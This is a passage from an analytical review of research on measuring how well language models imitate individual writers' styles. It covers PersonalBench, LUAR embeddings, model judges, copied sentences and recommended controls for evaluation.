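The overlap measures did about as well as the style embeddings at finding the author, probably partly because people tend to write about the same subjects. Every measure did worse on the generated texts, where GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU was within the margin of error. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, which assumes that a model always writes more like the person when it has a sample of their writing. That may not be true in every case.

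### Imitating everyday writers

Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested how well models imitate people who aren't famous. They used texts by 400 writers of emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts. For each test text, GPT-4.1 wrote a summary of the content, and another model wrote a new text from the summary and five random samples of the same person's writing. An attribution program then predicted who wrote the new text, and a verification program predicted whether it had the same author as the original. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash without and with the samples.

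| Kind of writing | Right author in first five guesses (%) | Judged to have the same author (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7 → 92.2 | 93.9 → 97.4 |
| Email | 28.9 → 59.6 | 86.0 → 96.4 |
| Reddit | 19.1 → 35.6 | 53.3 → 65.9 |
| Blogs | 19.6 → 44.3 | 10.4 → 21.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The figures without samples make me doubt the claim about structured writing.

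For news, a model that had seen nothing by the journalist passed verification 94% of the time, and writing samples helped less than they did for any other kind of text. The verification program compared each new article with the one it summarised, so the two shared their content, and journalists also tend to keep to their own subjects. On blogs, the program rejected nine in ten unpersonalized texts despite the shared content, so there it must have relied on something other than content.

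In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the random samples with five on the same topic as the text to be written. Averaged over three models, the share of texts for which the right author appeared in the first five guesses fell from 69% to 36% for emails, from 44% to 22% for blog posts, and from 35% to 17% for Reddit posts. In LongLaMP, relevant samples had scored higher than random ones on word overlap in every comparison, so the better way to choose samples depends on the measure.

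The researchers suspect that samples on one topic are too uniform to show a person's habits. Shared subject matter can't easily explain the drop, because samples on the right topic should have made the author's usual subjects more prominent. However, a third measure, based on countable features of style, changed by at most 2.5 points. Random emails may simply contain more text that recurs regardless of topic, such as a signature.

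### PersonalBench

Without reference points, it is hard to say whether a similarity score is good. Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, supplies them by also scoring real texts, both by the same person and by different people. The experiment used 50 bloggers whose posts date from 1999 to 2004. A language model, Qwen 3, wrote five posts for each blogger in each of four ways, 1,000 in all:

- from a neutral summary of a real post, with no information about the blogger
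- with five of the blogger's other posts and an instruction to imitate them
- with a written style profile drawn from up to ten posts, but without the posts
- with three of the blogger's posts, three by other people to avoid imitating, and figures such as average sentence length

Sawant scored the results with three kinds of measure. LUAR, an author embedding trained on Reddit comments, compared five generated posts at a time with five real ones. A second language model, GLM-4, listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked each generated post for them. It separately judged whether the same person could have written the generated post and a real one. The third measure was the cosine similarity of the frequencies of 60 function words. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the function-word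 scores for real posts.

| Posts compared with the blogger's own | LUAR | Traits present | Judged same author | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| From sample posts | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| From a written profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| From contrasts with other bloggers | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
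| Real posts by another blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

Measured with LUAR, every method's output was less similar to the blogger's writing than a random stranger's posts were, and the scores hardly differed between methods. But on the other measures, the profile did best on traits and function words, and the contrasts did best on the judge's verdicts.

Across the 1,000 posts, the correlations between LUAR, the trait score and the function-word score were all between 0.01 and 0.07, so none of them can replace another. Sawant infers that they measure different things, but the correlations could also be weak because the measures are unreliable or because posts by a single model vary too little in style.

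The function-word score is the easiest measure of imitation to dismiss here. Unpersonalized posts score 0.741 and the blogger's own posts score 0.742, probably because the model uses function words at roughly average rates.

### When the prompt contains the person's wording

To compare a generated text with a real one, researchers usually ask the model to write about the same thing. The simplest way is to put the opening of the real text in the prompt, but this also gives the model a sample of the style.

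Sawant found that the judge attributed 50% of the unpersonalized posts to the blogger when the prompt contained the real post's first sentence, but only 22% when it contained a neutral summary instead. The leak also reversed a comparison between methods. Posts written from samples matched the blogger's traits 8 percentage points less often than unpersonalized posts when the prompts contained first sentences, but 5 points more often when they contained summaries.

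A neutral summary can also remove too much. One blogger's real post was a list of links to entries from a year earlier. The summary described it only as a retrospective look at old entries, and the model working from the profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how time flies. Another post quoted a poem by John Henry Newman in full, and the model invented an anonymous poem instead. A list of links is partly layout, and so partly style, but the instructions asked for two or three paragraphs, which ruled out a list.

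### Circular judging and other problems with model judges

Posts written from a profile contained 54% of the blogger's listed traits, while the blogger's own posts contained only 43%, so the share of listed traits a post contains isn't a reliable measure of how much it sounds like the blogger.

Sawant's explanation is that the test is circular. One language model writes down the features it finds in the blogger's posts. Another lists the features it finds in such posts and checks the output for them. Using models from different companies doesn't prevent this, because both may pick out the same conspicuous features. The score then measures how well the generator followed a description, whether or not the description fits the person.

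The traits were also poor evidence of who wrote a text. Other bloggers' posts contained 39% of them, nearly as many as the blogger's own. When the judge listed traits three times for each of ten bloggers, the lists had an average Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) of 0.22. For two lists of five, that means fewer than two traits in common.

The same-author verdicts have a different problem. The judge accepted only 30% of the blogger's own posts, compared with 22% of the unpersonalized generated posts and 7% of other bloggers' posts. Oddly, generic machine text passed about three times as often as another person's writing. One likely reason is that the generated posts retold the blogger's real posts and so covered the same subjects, although the judge was told to ignore the topic.

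Other experiments show that a judge's reliability varies greatly with the material. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave GPT-4o a 500-word passage and asked which of two continuations was the human author's. When GPT-4o had written the other continuation, it chose correctly 68% of the time, and the same-conversation embedding did so 82% of the time. On fiction, the judge scored 96% and the embedding 70%, but on podcast transcripts the judge scored 33% and the embedding 100%. The judge's overall accuracy rose to 85% when a Llama model had written the other continuation. GPT-4o may be biased toward its own prose, though Llama's may also be easier to distinguish from a human's.

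Newer judges still agree poorly with people about style. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected human ratings of texts in ten languages that language models had rewritten in the style of a sample, and compared 32 automatic measures with those ratings. The correlation with people's style scores was only 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. The best measure reached 0.40. Both judges were far better at detecting leakage, where content from the style sample appears in the rewritten text, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.76.

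A measure can rise with the human ratings in one language and fall as they rise in another, and averaging over languages hides this. So Jangra and de Wynter also trained a separate program for each language to predict the ratings from a measure's scores. On their scale, 0 means no better than always predicting the average rating, and 1 means as close to the consensus as a typical human rater. For style, the best single measures reached 0.43, and a combination of all of them reached 0.78.

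The combination is promising, but it must be trained on human ratings. The two best single measures were a semantic embedding and a count of copied wording, so the raters may have mistaken shared content or copied phrases for shared style. Also, the samples in nine of the languages were corrected machine translations, so their style is only partly the original author's.

### What a low LUAR score means

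LUAR is the best validated of PersonalBench's measures. Given five real posts at a time, it separated same-blogger from different-blogger pairs with an AUC of 0.96. But it was trained on human writing, so a machine's text may score low simply because a machine wrote it.

In an invented example, each text has four numbers, one each for habits common to people, habits common to the model, Nadia's own habits and Omar's own habits.

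| Text | Vector | Similarity to Nadia's real text |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's real text | (3, 0, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Omar's real text | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 9 / 13 = 0.69 |
| Model's imitation of Nadia | (0, 3, 2, 0) | 4 / 13 = 0.31 |
| Model's imitation of Omar | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |

The model has copied all of Nadia's habits, yet its text scores far below Omar's. A score below a stranger's can therefore mean that the model failed to pick up the person's habits or failed to drop its own. Either failure would stop the text from sounding like Nadia, but they need different remedies.

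Sawant argues that LUAR does more than detect machine text, because it can tell posts generated for one blogger from posts generated for another with an AUC of 0.918. The two imitations in the example also differ from each other. This shows that LUAR responds to something besides machine origin, but it doesn't rule out a large penalty on all the generated posts.

The 0.918 may not come from style either. All the posts generated for one blogger retell the same five real posts. If Sawant compared them in groups of five, as for the main scores, any two groups for the same blogger had the same content. LUAR responds to content, as its low content-independence score showed. Calculating the AUC for unpersonalized posts alone, written from different summaries, would show how much of the 0.918 depends on subject matter.

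A more informative test is whether a generated post is closer to its target's real posts than to another blogger's, since a penalty for machine text affects both comparisons. Here the AUC was only 0.632, with an average similarity of 0.497 to the target and 0.459 to another blogger. Part of this small difference is probably due to content, because the unpersonalized posts, whose only link to the blogger was the summary, already scored 0.484 against the right blogger. PersonalBench therefore gives good reason to think these prompts transferred little personal style, but the gap between the generated and human scores is a poor measure of how much they transferred.

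### Stronger models and copied sentences

Qwen 3 wrote posts for PersonalBench, and GLM-4 did so in a smaller repeat. Both models had 32 billion parameters, which Sawant compressed to 4 bits each so that the models would run on a laptop chip. Larger models might imitate people better.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six stronger models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model saw three reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product, which controls for topic better than PersonalBench does. The paper compared reviews by LUAR distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their LUAR embeddings. Real reviews were on average 0.20 apart if they were by the same person and 0.37 apart if they were by different people. A generated review passed as the reviewer's if its distance from the reviewer's own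 writing was below 0.26. The detailed prompt described features of style to imitate and forbade copying.

| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Passed (%) | Sentences copied exactly, simple and detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5 | 743 and 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 11 and 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 13 and 1 |
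| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0 | 34 and 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 38 and 2 |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying the reviewer's sentences. For example, its output included "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part", and the reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". LUAR can't distinguish a sentence in the reviewer's style from one the reviewer wrote.

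However, some repetition is part of a person's style. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's texts with the other three, they found 58 identical sentences. Most of the models repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. An evaluation should therefore compare a model's copying with the person's own rate of repetition.

Claude Opus 4.5 copied little and came about as close to the target as another human reviewer would. The models in PersonalBench did worse, though the texts and procedures differ too much for a precise comparison. The researchers used LUAR to pick the most consistent reviewers, which probably made the task easier. The six models were available in January 2026, so the results don't settle what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

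A classifier using only words and pairs of words could distinguish the six models and the human reviewers with 87% accuracy. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the best clues. Several appear twice in the list, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. If so, part of the difference between people and models may come from typography, which is easy to standardize before scoring.

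Methods other than prompting can also imitate someone. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which attacks designed to fool authorship programs succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. Abbas describes *IMPersona*, an experiment in which models chatted with people while posing as someone those people knew. Models fine-tuned on that person's messages were more convincing than models that only had examples in the prompt, although they sometimes jumped between topics. Because the judges were acquaintances, the result doesn't depend on an embedding, but what the model knew about the person may also have convinced them.

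### What writers notice in edited drafts

A person can also correct the model's style by hand. In the editing experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, described earlier, Baumler and colleagues also had the 81 participants write some texts unassisted. The researchers used LUAR to compare the drafts, the edited versions and the unassisted texts.

Editing moved the model's drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participant's own writing. The edited texts were also more like that participant's unassisted writing than like other participants', so people weren't just making the drafts sound generally human. Some changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". But the edited texts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the participant's own.

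The writers didn't seem to notice, rating the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone. For the drafts and edited texts, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.244 with LUAR's similarity scores, so the scores account for about 6% of the variation in the ratings (0.244² ≈ 0.06).

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations: people may overlook traces of the model's style, or LUAR may respond to features that people don't consider part of their style. The study's design allows a third, because each participant's unassisted texts were for different tasks from the edited ones. Someone who writes apologies and wedding vows differently would get a low LUAR score even for a good edit. The participants also made up the details and didn't send the texts to anyone, which may have made them less demanding.

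For an assistant, the writer's satisfaction may matter more than the embedding's score. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 writers chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unedited. But the recipient of an apology may know the writer's style well, and the study didn't ask any recipients.

### Controls for a sound evaluation

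Several of these problems disappear if a system writes the same thing for different people. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) does this by having GPT-4o rewrite one fixed source text in the style of every target author. Suppose a system writes the same notice about a cycling event for Nadia and for Omar, and an embedding compares both versions with other texts by each of them. The similarities are invented:

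| | Nadia's other texts | Omar's other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice written for Nadia | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Notice written for Omar | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Omar's notice is closer to Nadia's texts than to his own, perhaps because she often writes about cycling. Comparing both notices with the same person's texts removes this effect. Each person's texts are closer to that person's notice than to the other one, by 0.05 in both cases. The same model wrote both notices from the same content, so the subject and the model's usual style can't easily explain these differences.

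Five further precautions follow from the failures above:

1. The request should contain none of the person's wording, and the evaluation should include unpersonalized output. If that output already scores well, the request or the measure is giving credit for something other than personalization.
2. The texts used for scoring should be different from those the system saw, on other subjects but in the same register. Otherwise copied phrases or a formal tone can pass for personal style.
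3. The evaluation should count copied sentences and stray facts separately, since Nadia's notice could also score well by mentioning her brakes.
4. The system and the judge shouldn't both rely on a language model's description of the person. Any judge should also rate real texts by the person and by others without knowing which is which.
5. One version of the test should replace the person's samples with another user's, matched for topic and register, much as in the test of ENOUGH.

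Even with these precautions, the tests only measure resemblance to past writing. To find out whether Nadia wants the notice worded that way, researchers would have to ask her to choose between versions with the same content, preferably for a notice she plans to send. They could separately show her friends several versions, including one she wrote, and ask which is hers.
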